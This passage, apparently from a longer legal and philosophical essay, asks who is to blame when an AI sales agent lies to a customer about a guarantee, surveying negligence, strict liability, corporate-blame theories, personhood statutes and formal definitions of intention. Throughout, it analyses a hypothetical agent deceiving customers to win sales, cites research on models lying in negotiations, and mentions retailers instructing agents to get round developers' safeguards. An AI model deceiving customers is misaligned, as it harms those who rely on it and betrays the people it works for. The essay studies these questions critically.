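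In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant applies systems intentionality to the Commonwealth itself as a thought experiment. The scheme averaged the incomes of people on income support, many of whom have unstable earnings. Anyone who considered those two features together could see that it would produce false debts. Bant argues that an organisation knows the basic features of a system it has adopted, and that the Commonwealth therefore knew this too. The Commonwealth also kept those features unchanged until the scheme ended in 2020, despite years of complaints. She concludes that its stated purpose, to protect the integrity of the welfare system, was false.

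Bant allows for accidents, such as an employee pressing the wrong button or a programmer making a mistake when turning a policy into code. But once an organisation has put a system into use, she thinks courts should start by assuming that the organisation meant to do what the system does, and should expect it to produce evidence of any mistake. Claiming a mistake becomes less convincing the longer the organisation keeps using the system. A cook who follows a cake recipe and gets pancakes may have made an error, but if he keeps serving them to customers, we conclude that he means to make pancakes.

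This is a persuasive argument that the Commonwealth knew about the false debts, but it is harder to say whether it intended them. The royal commission heard that officials were under pressure to deliver the budget savings expected from the scheme. If those savings depended on collecting money that people didn't owe, false debts were part of how the scheme worked. If the government would have been just as happy to collect only real debts, the false ones were a known side effect.

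Robodebt was also unusually easy to understand. People had chosen its method, which was a division sum, and anyone could work out the consequences by hand. The retailer can read the sales agent's instructions, which don't mention lying, but can't find the agent's method by reading the model's weights. A court would therefore have to rely more on what the agent did over time and how the retailer responded.

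### A company that trained its system not to lie

Suppose the developer spent months training the model not to deceive customers. The retailer told the agent never to misstate a guarantee and checked a sample of chats every week. If the agent lies to a customer anyway, did either company intend to deceive her?

If courts treated the agent exactly like an employee, as Diamantis proposes in his later article, the retailer could be guilty despite its precautions. An employer can also be guilty when a human salesman disobeys orders, but the salesman has a guilty intention that the court can attribute to the employer. The agent may have no intention, and if it does have one, both companies tried to prevent it. A court that attributed that intention to the retailer would be inventing intent, and its verdict wouldn't distinguish this retailer from one that had hoped the agent would lie.

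Gervais and Nay could reply that intent is a legal tool, and that the law may attribute it to a company that had none when there is a good reason to. Protecting the customer may be reason enough in a civil claim. But the reply doesn't work for blame, because we blame a deliberate liar more than a careful firm whose precautions failed, and a court that finds intent in both can no longer use intent to tell them apart.

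Those who infer intent from a pattern of conduct have a better reply. One lie among thousands of honest answers wouldn't show that a human sales team meant to deceive, so by the same standard it doesn't show that the retailer did. On Bant's model, safeguards are part of the system and help show what the company was trying to achieve. Mukherjee and Chang also count safeguards as evidence about the standard of care. On all these views, honest efforts to prevent lying count in the company's favour.

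They wouldn't protect the retailer indefinitely. Suppose the weekly check turns up forty lies, each followed by a sale, and the retailer leaves the agent running through the Christmas season, knowing that it will deceive more customers. If managers also count on the extra revenue in their sales targets, there is a good case that deception has become the retailer's chosen means, even though it began as a fault everyone had tried to prevent.

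A court would also need to look at what the training actually rewarded. A developer might train a model to be honest in one set of exercises and reward it for closing sales in another, without checking whether it closed them honestly. The honesty training would then be weak evidence of what the developer wanted. If the retailer wrote its instructions to get round the developer's safeguards, a court could find intent in the ordinary way. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) denies that an AI agent can have criminal intent and would reserve offences of intent for people who knowingly bypass such safeguards.

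Inferring intent from patterns is fairer to careful companies, but it leaves part of the original gap, because the first customer to hear the lie would still have been deceived without any company intending it.

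## The view that AI has no intent and people answer for the risk

The first customer to hear the lie may still have a good claim, because much of the law doesn't depend on intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law of AI should work the same way. In their view, today's AI systems don't have intentions as people do, so rules that depend on intent could let companies escape liability by using AI. They compare an AI system to an agent that intends nothing but creates risks, and would hold the people and companies that build and use it responsible for those risks.

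### Replacing intent with a standard of conduct

Ayres and Balkin describe two ways courts already deal with people whose thoughts they can't read and organisations that may have no thoughts. A court can ascribe an intention to the defendant, as American tort law does when someone acts knowing that harm is substantially certain. Or it can apply an objective standard, which compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Under that standard, a driver who hits a cyclist in plain view can be negligent even if she was doing her best.

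Ayres and Balkin would use both. Where a rule requires intent, courts would presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. But Ayres and Balkin rely mostly on the objective standard to decide whether a person or company is liable. A court would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care, even if a human who did what the program did would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a trustee, replacing the trustee with software wouldn't lower the standard.

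Defamation law shows why Ayres and Balkin prefer this. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule protects some careless speakers, because people who feared losing a lawsuit over an honest mistake might keep quiet about things the public ought to hear. A program has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

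Ayres and Balkin give the example of a language model that invents crimes when someone asks it what crimes a certain person has committed. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model was malicious. They compare it to a badly designed product, and would ask whether its designers chose the training material carefully, tested for false accusations and filtered them out. Users do have intentions, so Ayres and Balkin would treat it as malice if a user wrote a prompt to obtain defamatory claims about a politician, whether or not the claims were true.

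The argument about liberty is less convincing because, as Ayres and Balkin insist, the responsible parties are always human beings, who can be frightened into withdrawing a useful service. Ayres and Balkin partly meet this worry by asking only for reasonable precautions, so a filter doesn't have to catch everything. That seems fair when the penalty is damages, but it is much harder to accept if a manager could go to prison for fraud because she tested an AI sales agent badly. They work out their proposal in detail only for defamation and copyright, where most disputes are about money.

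### The sales agent without intent

Negligence is the most obvious substitute for intent in the washing-machine case. Before launch, the retailer could have asked the agent about a hundred guarantees and compared its answers with the product record. If a reasonable retailer would have done so and this one didn't, it was negligent. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about injuries caused by AI agents, argues that excusing a developer because the path to the harm was novel or obscure misallocates responsibility. By the same reasoning, the retailer needed only to foresee that a sales agent might tell customers something false, even if nobody could have foreseen this particular lie or the reason for it.

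A retailer that tested its agent thoroughly wasn't negligent, so a customer who had only a negligence claim would lose. Under strict liability she would win, because the retailer would have to pay for the agent's false statements however careful it had been. This rule is simple, and it gives the retailer a reason to look for precautions that a court might never think to require. But a strict liability verdict doesn't establish whether the retailer did anything wrong.

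Recklessness comes closer to blame, because the person at fault must have known about the risk. Gervais and Nay argue that published research makes it harder to claim ignorance of the risk. They see the deception in their negotiation experiment as a predictable by-product of pursuing a goal. As evidence like this builds up, a company that deploys an agent can't credibly call a similar lie a freak accident. They expect courts to treat more launches in high-risk fields as reckless, and to reserve negligence for risks that nobody has yet documented, such as those of a new capability.

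However, a person on trial may not know about a risk that researchers know well. A jury may disbelieve a technology executive who claims never to have heard that sales agents lie, but the owner of a small shop may be telling the truth. The research can also help a defendant, since a sales director who chose GPT-5.5 because of its honesty in the KnownLieBench tests took the risk seriously. If he knew the results but, to save money, chose a model that often lied and added no further checks, there would be a good case that he was reckless. Gervais and Nay have fields like finance and healthcare in mind, and a court might not consider $180 of extra cover as serious. Still, even a modest risk is hard to justify when software could check the agent's answers for almost nothing.

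Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it doesn't. The rule covers people who avoid finding out, which lawyers call wilful blindness, and Gervais and Nay would apply it to companies that refuse to test their systems. Suppose customers complain about the guarantees, an engineer offers to investigate, and the sales director tells her not to because he suspects what she will find. He could then count as knowing that the agent misleads customers. A director who never thought of testing wouldn't count as knowing, because he wasn't aware of a high probability that the agent misled anyone. Even the director who stopped the investigation would have only knowledge, and some offences require purpose.

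Gervais and Nay also suggest endangerment offences, which punish people for creating a risk even if no harm follows. The Code already makes it an offence to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, but a false guarantee doesn't do that. A legislature could create a new offence of deploying an AI system without adequate controls. The retailer might then commit the offence by launching the agent, even before it had spoken to any customers, and prosecutors wouldn't have to explain whose lie it was. Gervais and Nay warn that a broad offence would discourage innovation and want to confine it to high-risk settings, which probably wouldn't include selling washing machines.

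### Punishing the system or changing the law around it

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) compare these options with punishing the AI system itself. They begin with the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that was given $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace as part of two artists' exhibition in Switzerland. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, then later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

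That case isn't very difficult, because people had given the program money to spend on such a site and could be questioned about it. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call Hard AI Crime, where a machine does something that would be criminal for a person, but no identifiable person is criminally at fault. They imagine a program that buys class materials for Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die. The programmers and the university had taken reasonable care.

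Abbott and Sarch think that punishing such a system could deter some harm and express society's condemnation, and that criminal law theory doesn't rule it out. They reject it because courts would need a way to decide what a program's mental state was, legislatures would have to make the program enough of a legal person to have obligations, and people might then trust machines more than they should. They also worry about "rights creep", in which systems that are first given only duties gradually gain rights, as they think has happened with American companies.

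Abbott and Sarch prefer to name a Responsible Person for each AI system. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier; for other systems, the owner, or failing that the developer or user. The Responsible Person would have legal duties to supervise the system, and would commit a crime by negligently or recklessly failing to carry them out. The conviction would be for that person's own failure, so the court wouldn't have to pretend that anyone shared the machine's guilt. Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about convicting a Responsible Person who had done nothing wrong.

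In the washing-machine case, the default might make the developer the Responsible Person because it supplied the model. That seems wrong if the developer trained the model carefully and the retailer gave it reckless instructions. Abbott and Sarch would let sophisticated parties agree on a different Responsible Person in advance, but a court would still need to look at what each party controlled.

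They also noted in 2019 that there had been no high-profile cases of Hard AI Crime, and accepted that the balance might change if such cases became common. Models now lie to simulated customers fairly often, so the balance may have changed. More frequent harm strengthens the case for doing something, but it doesn't make punishing machines any better than supervising the people who deploy them.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, objects to his proposed licence for high-stakes AI for similar reasons. It argues that requiring a system to be a moral agent is too demanding. A system might diagnose patients more accurately than doctors without being a moral agent, and patients would suffer if regulators kept it out of hospitals for that reason. Regulators can check how well it performs and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. The comment also says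 that AI that can reason is largely conceptual, which is out of date, but the point about diagnosis doesn't depend on that claim.

The comment is equally critical of List's fallback, a transfer of liability, because it makes someone bear the full burden of harm for which, by assumption, nobody is fully at fault. Directors control their company and belong to it, while a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool may have little control over how the tool changes. List could answer that the hospital agreed to take on liability when it bought the tool, but the comment argues that we would still need to show who can fairly be asked to agree. It recommends no-fault insurance, at least in medicine, which would compensate victims without anyone having to accept blame. Abbott and Sarch mention a similar fund, modelled on the American scheme for people injured by vaccines and funded by a tax on AI owners,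 developers or users.

But insurance would do little to stop the sales agent from lying unless retailers whose agents lied had to pay more. If every retailer paid the same amount into a fund, honest shops would in effect subsidise the others.

### Laws that already take this line

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Rivers (2024) ruled on the basis of negligence. The passenger, Jake Moffatt, had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave out misleading information, and that he suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada pointed out that the right policy was on another page of its website, but couldn't explain why customers should have to check one page against another.

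Air Canada also never explained why it shouldn't be liable for what the chatbot told people. Rivers rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, because it was "just a part of Air Canada's website". He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision like this one. The airline also gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so a company that could show months of careful testing might have a better defence against a negligence claim.

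California has since ruled out the separate-entity argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill in *AB 316* (2025), it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, so the law was a precaution.

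The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. The retailer couldn't argue that the agent had acted by itself, but it could still argue that the lie was unforeseeable or that the developer was more to blame. The customer would still have to prove every element of her claim.

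Several states have also acted to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with such bills since 2022, including some bills that declare AI systems non-conscious. Four of those states have passed them. North Dakota is one of the four, but its legislature removed the ban from its bill before passing it (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). Tennessee enacted its law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes the progress of bills in Oklahoma and Ohio.

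| State | What the measure does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | Bars granting personhood to AI | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state's code, without banning AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code | Law since April 2026 |
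| Oklahoma | Addresses AI consciousness and personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Would declare AI nonsentient, deny it personhood and make its users liable for harm | Pending in June 2026 |

Thad Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, wants courts to make clear that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports. Under his bill, users would be liable for harm, and developers, manufacturers and parent companies could be liable in some circumstances, Strohacker explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*.

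Idaho's law prevents an AI system from being a legal person, but leaves open which person should answer for it, or whether anyone should. It also preserves the legal status of existing companies, as the text in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation* shows, so people could still use a company as a shield. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that the law can already hold several parties responsible, and that banning AI liability adds nothing to corporate accountability. In an article excerpted by Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it, and denying it legal personhood doesn't provide one.

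### When the offence is deceit

Under any of these substitutes, the law could compensate the customer without finding that anyone meant to deceive her. She may feel that this misses what happened to her. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, use the term "satisfaction gap" for the worry that the law's treatment of AI may not meet the public's desire for punishment. Proving that the retailer was careless, or even reckless, may also not be enough to convict it of criminal fraud, which generally requires an intention to deceive or cheat.

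Ayres and Balkin's presumption that AI programs intend foreseeable consequences could, in theory, supply the missing intent. But it would apply equally if the agent had misread a badly formatted product record, provided that such errors were foreseeable. A court that relied on it couldn't draw the distinction between a lie and a mistake that fraud law requires.

A better reply is that the verdict should describe what the people involved did. Someone who recklessly causes a death is generally guilty of manslaughter rather than murder, but the death is still treated as serious. A legislature could likewise make reckless deployment a serious offence, with correspondingly severe penalties, without calling it fraud. If someone at the retailer did want the agent to lie, prosecutors could still charge that person with fraud. Gervais and Nay add that stretching the mental elements of crimes too far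 could damage the credibility of criminal law.

This reply works well if the sales agent had no intentions, because then nobody meant to deceive the customer and a verdict of recklessness leaves nothing out. If the agent did mean to deceive her, the comparison with manslaughter is less apt, because a verdict that the retailer was reckless would leave out the agent's intent. Ayres and Balkin limit their claim to the AI systems that existed when they wrote in 2024, and allow that later ones might be different.

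## The view that neither companies nor AI systems deserve blame

Some sceptics would not blame the sales agent even if it had meant to deceive the customer, and others would not blame the retailer that used it. Anyone who accepts both positions thinks only human beings can deserve blame. Most writers concentrate on either companies or machines, so it matters whether an argument against blaming one also works against blaming the other.

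### The people who did it

In a 1983 article, the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued that companies are not morally responsible for anything they do. In his view, the individuals through whom a company acts are the ones who bring the act about. If the retailer's staff send out a false leaflet about guarantees, particular people write and post it. Blaming the retailer may let them escape blame, while the cost of a fine falls on shareholders, customers and cleaners who had nothing to do with the leaflet.

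In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that we can't blame companies even if they have beliefs and intentions. They reason that if the employees who did something wrong are to blame for it, the company has an excuse, because it can only do what its members make it do. Bhargava and Velasquez compare the company to a person who has to commit a crime because an evil neuroscientist has altered his brain.

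Even if none of the employees is to blame, it doesn't follow that the company is. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a mafia boss who plans to shoot a rival at a wedding. Before he can, the toddler in his arms fires a gun, thinking it's a toy, and kills the rival. Although the boss wanted that death and the toddler isn't to blame for it, the boss didn't commit murder, because his intention didn't cause the shot. In the same way, a company isn't to blame just because it had a bad intention and its staff happened to do what it intended.

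Defenders of corporate blame need to explain how a company's intention causes what its staff do, but often they can. For example, a safety committee's official finding can lead staff to keep selling a product. The comparison with the neuroscientist is less convincing, because he is an outsider who overrides his victim's own way of deciding, whereas a company can decide only through its members. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, add that a person's choices also depend on events in her brain. This doesn't excuse her if her own commitments and reasoning largely shape those events. By the same standard, a company controls what it does when its established commitments largely shape how its employees behave at work.

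Bhargava and Velasquez also object that theories of corporate responsibility leave no room for excuses. If a mole planted at BP by a foreign official had caused an oil spill, BP wouldn't be to blame, but they think the theories can't explain why. A defender of these theories could reply that the mole wasn't acting on BP's commitments. Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, argues that a company might even be able to plead duress in very limited circumstances.

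### Whose free will?

In 2020 the Californian energy company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a wildfire that destroyed the town of Paradise. Its chief executive, who had not worked there at the time of the fire, took responsibility on behalf of its 23,000 employees. The plea agreement limited the sentence to a fine of about $3.5 million. In *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation*, Lawson (2025) uses the case to argue that courts should stop convicting companies.

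Lawson points out that criminal law excuses people who act under duress, because a threat has taken away their free choice. He thinks a company is always in a similar position, since its will comes from somebody else. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), managers had told a purchasing agent not to join a boycott of a supplier. He threatened the supplier anyway, out of personal pique, and a federal appeals court held the company criminally liable. Lawson would punish only the individuals whose free choices cause a crime, and he accepts that sometimes there will be nobody to punish.

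The Hilton case is a good argument against *respondeat superior*, but a weaker one against convicting a company whose leaders chose the crime. Lawson therefore considers a version in which senior managers approve the boycott after thorough debate. He thinks the company would still be unfree, because its will came from the managers' minds.

He assumes a libertarian view of free will, on which people can choose between alternatives and earlier causes don't fix everything they do. Björnsson and Hess rely on a compatibilist view, on which an agent can be free even if earlier causes fix its choices, provided it responds to reasons and acts on its own commitments. In *Do Group Agents Have Free Will?*, List (2024) argues that group agents can have free will even in a recognisably libertarian sense, which includes being able to do otherwise. After all, the managers who debated the boycott could have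 rejected it.

Lawson would say that this freedom belonged to the managers, not the company. But he also quotes a judge who called free will a "scientifically unprovable assumption" that courts must make about people. If courts only assume that people have free will, Lawson needs a reason not to assume the same of companies. His reason is that companies have no minds, so his argument about free will depends on an argument about minds.

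### Guilt without feeling

A refund might not satisfy the washing-machine customer. She may want whoever lied to her to recognise that it was wrong and feel bad about it. If blame is partly a demand for guilt, it seems pointless to blame a company, which apparently can't feel any. The philosopher Paul Russell, whom Björnsson and Hess quote, thinks that feelings such as guilt also give people a separate motive to behave well. He compares people who lack these feelings to people who can't feel fear in danger. A company without such feelings might understand that it had done wrong but apologise only when it was good for business.

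Björnsson and Hess reply by looking at what guilt does. Someone who feels guilty believes she is at fault, keeps thinking about what she did, and is disposed to make amends and change her ways. They imagine a chemical company called Acme, which a competitor accuses of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes that Acme is responsible. It reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, and begins a long and expensive assessment of the damage so that it can clean up the river. Over time, employees become more careful about pollution. This can all happen even if nobody at Acme feels guilty or believes the accusation.

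It can also look like public relations, especially since Acme publicises its donations to environmental causes. Björnsson and Hess answer that Acme may compensate its victims simply because its policy is to do so when it causes harm, even if it first adopted that policy to protect its image. Human guilt may have evolved for strategic reasons too. This reply is reasonable, and it suggests checking whether Acme continues the cleanup once press coverage ends.

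They are less convincing about pain. They deny that guilt has to hurt, but suggest that if it does, the internal conflict in a company changing its values may be disruptive and unwelcome enough to count as pain. If a company had poisoned a river, the people living beside it would probably not accept a difficult reorganisation as remorse.

Rich argues instead that companies do have emotions, which they draw from the emotions of their members. This argument doesn't apply to an AI model, because a model has no members. Björnsson and Hess's approach could apply to one, but as well as apologising, the sales agent would have to correct what it said about the guarantee, help the customer cancel her cover and stop telling other customers the same lie, even when nobody was checking.

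### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that behaving well would never be enough. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie could give to charity or betray a friend without ever feeling sympathy or shame. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some respects, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail but feel nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

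1. A moral agent has to be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, it has to care about what makes it a reason, such as somebody's pain.
3. Something that has never felt pleasure or pain can't understand or care about such things.
4. So something that feels nothing can't be a moral agent.

Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot and moves when she says that it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, because it has no idea what pain is. Véliz also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but lack remorse and sympathy. Some philosophers deny that psychopaths are fully responsible for what they do. Véliz claims that feeling is necessary for moral agency, but allows that it may not be enough, since psychopaths do feel some things.

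Parts of Véliz's case are out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. She also predicted that a program with a rule against making people cry would go wrong when a child needed a vaccination, unless somebody added an exception. Language models can now explain why vaccinating a crying child is right without anyone adding that exception, and an argument in a chat can change what they do. Véliz could accept this and still say the models are only imitating concern.

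Step 3 is the most doubtful part of the argument. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, so we can understand a particular pain without having felt it, but she thinks we need to have felt some pain. That is plausible for cruelty, but less so for the lie about the guarantee. To see why the lie was wrong, the agent mainly had to understand that the customer wanted to keep her $180 and was relying on the agent for the truth. Véliz can reply that a con man understands this too and doesn't care, and that caring requires feeling. Whether caring requires feeling is much harder to settle than whether the agent understood.

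She also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame and become more reckless. This is a good reason to keep blaming those people, but it doesn't show that an algorithm could never be to blame too. As Bhargava and Velasquez point out in their discussion of companies, responsibility for a bad event isn't a fixed amount to be shared out.

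If Véliz is right, companies can't be moral agents either unless they can feel. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively argues that group agents have no conscious experience. He draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system works as a unified whole. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees with List's conclusion. Since List also thinks companies can be responsible, he has to reject some part of Véliz's argument. *Zombies Incorporated* describes companies as "zombie agents" that only mimic real agents, but recommends treating them as responsible to a limited extent, partly as a bluff, because this may help them behave better.

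### Goals that someone else installed

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä are willing to suppose that engineers could give robots consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible, because of how the robots got those values.

The argument for this view relies on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann does philosophy for twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it just as much and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, even though their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

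Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is like Beth. A robot may learn a great deal by itself, but it would never do or learn anything if somebody hadn't given it an initial goal, such as a reward to maximise. If it can't get rid of that goal, the actions it takes to pursue it aren't fully its own.

Hakli and Mäkelä make a related argument about groups. People set up a company for a purpose, which becomes the core of its values, and they design its decision-making procedures. Even when those procedures lead to a conclusion the members reject, as in the discursive dilemma, the members wanted a company that would work this way. Hakli and Mäkelä admit that this argument doesn't fully apply to robots, because a company always remains under its members' control, while a robot can eventually act without its makers.

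Human beings don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of cause matters, and that robots' values come from something close to brainwashing. A soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary may later question them and become a peace activist, but Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could abandon its programmed goals. However, they also say that a value can be compelled even if no other agent caused it. If so, any drive that evolution gave us and that we can't shed would seem to be compelled too, and they would have to explain why we are still responsible for acting on it. Gudmunsen (2025) argues in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility.

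Beth's case is also persuasive partly because the brainwashers destroyed values that she had spent years refining. A new AI model has no earlier values to destroy. Mele extends his argument to a devil who creates someone with fixed values, but it is less obvious that this person has suffered any interference.

The retailer gave the sales agent its goal of raising revenue, but that goal didn't require it to lie. A human salesman also gets his targets from his employer, and we still blame him if he meets them by cheating. Hakli and Mäkelä would do better to focus on the agent's readiness to lie, which probably came from its training. If good reasons could lead the agent to give up that readiness, it would be more like the mercenary than like a robot with a fixed goal.

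### Whether theories of companies help with AI

Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that we can't use theories of corporate responsibility to determine whether AI systems are responsible. Most of the moral reasons for and against blaming companies concern the people inside them. Punishing a company may lead its shareholders to watch its managers more closely, for instance, but an AI model has no shareholders or managers. Bhargava and Velasquez think that punishing a self-driving car for killing someone would be about as productive as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. They accept that the law can treat anything as responsible, as it has with pigs and grasshoppers, but this doesn't show that a robot could deserve blame. They leave that question open and say that anyone who thinks a robot could be responsible should argue for it directly.

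Proponents of this view are right that the reasons for punishing companies don't carry over easily to AI systems. But their argument assumes that AI agents aren't made up of other agents, which is no longer always true. So theories about groups could still help with teams of AI agents.

### Is feeling required?

It is hard to seriously blame companies while exempting AI systems just because they feel nothing. If blame requires feelings, and companies have none, PG&E's guilt was a legal fiction. That fiction may be useful, but it sets no moral precedent for blaming an AI system. If blame doesn't require feelings, lacking them isn't enough to rule out AI systems.

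| If blame requires... | Companies | AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conscious feelings of its own | Ruled out, unless companies are conscious | Ruled out, unless they are conscious |
| Something that does the work of guilt | Some may qualify | Depends on how they respond to having done wrong |
| Emotions, which it may draw from its members | Some may qualify | A single model has no members to draw on |
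| Values that nobody else installed | Doubtful, because members set the company's purpose | Doubtful, because developers and deployers set their goals |

Rich's account would let us blame companies but not AI models, since only companies have members with feelings. But it makes a company's capacity for guilt depend on what its employees feel. If all of Acme's employees privately thought the accusation was false, its efforts to clean up the river would not express guilt, however much the company changed.

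Sceptics who blame neither companies nor AI systems avoid the inconsistency of blaming one but not the other. But they have to accept that if an AI system causes harm even though everyone at the retailer and the developer took proper care, there is a responsibility gap, and no one is to blame.

Someone who thinks companies can deserve blame without feeling anything needs a reason other than a lack of feeling to excuse the AI sales agent. They could argue that it has no real goals, or that moral reasons don't reliably affect what it does. Both claims are easier to test by experiment than whether it feels anything.

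## Do today's AI systems have intentions?

Researchers can test whether the sales agent has real goals, but only with a definition of intention that the agent could fail to meet. The philosopher Michael Bratman ties intention to planning. Someone who intends to visit Leeds on Friday has stopped debating whether to go. She looks up trains, turns down a dinner invitation that would clash, and finds another route if the line is closed. Someone who would merely like to visit Leeds may do none of this.

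Bratman's account suggests that an AI agent with intentions should keep its goal when something gets in the way, change its methods if they fail, and avoid steps that would defeat its own plan. The account is less useful for judging the intention behind a single sentence in a chat. For example, the sales agent may have said "twelve months" to make the customer believe it, or her false belief may have been a by-product of something else. Computer scientists have written definitions to distinguish such cases.

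### The lie in numbers

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) begins with a simple test, by which someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to it. The test fails when someone has two reasons to act and either would be enough. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch, and he gains from each death. He would still plant it if it could kill only Rufus or only Sibella, so by the simple test he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that together give him his reason to act. If both people were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both deaths.

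Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this approach. In their basic definition, an agent that did *a* intended to cause outcome *o* if some alternative, *a′*, would have been just as good for the agent had *a′* been certain to cause *o* as well. Their formal version amounts to this condition:

value of *a′* with *o* guaranteed ≥ value of *a*

Suppose lying is worth 10 to the sales agent, because the customer believes the lie and buys the extra cover. Honesty is worth 6, because a customer who knows the truth is less likely to buy the cover. Each sale the agent makes by lying also takes a customer from a rival insurer.

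| What would happen whether the agent lied or not | Value of lying | Value of honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular | 10 | 6 |
| The customer believes the guarantee lasts one year | 10 | 10 |
| The rival loses a customer | 10 | 6 |

If the customer were going to believe the falsehood anyway, honesty would also be worth 10 and the agent would have no reason to lie. So the agent intended her to believe it. If the rival were going to lose anyway, honesty would still be worth only 6 and the agent would still have a reason to lie. The rival's loss was therefore a side effect, even if the agent foresaw it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect something the agent values. The rival's loss doesn't meet the second condition because it can't affect anything this agent values.

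Some lies serve more than one purpose. Suppose lying gains 4 points over honesty, 3 from the false belief and 1 from ending the chat sooner. Honesty would score 9 if the false belief were guaranteed, 7 if a short chat were guaranteed, and 10 only if both were. Ward and colleagues would say the agent intended both outcomes, but not the rival's loss, because they count only the smallest set of outcomes that makes honesty score as well as lying.

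This definition matches the *Model Penal Code*'s idea of purpose and is narrower than intent in American tort law.

Whether someone intended a harm can depend on how we describe the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If we treat the collision and the man's death as separate events, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death, because the collision alone stops the trolley. If we treat them as one event, that person intends the death. The retailer's lawyer might likewise argue that the agent aimed only to have the customer read the words "twelve months". That argument is weaker, because the lie makes money only if the customer believes it, whereas the trolley would stop even if the man survived.

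### From a definition to a test

We can't look up an AI system's values directly, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition, in which researchers fix an outcome in advance and check whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player is supposed to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had never intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was.

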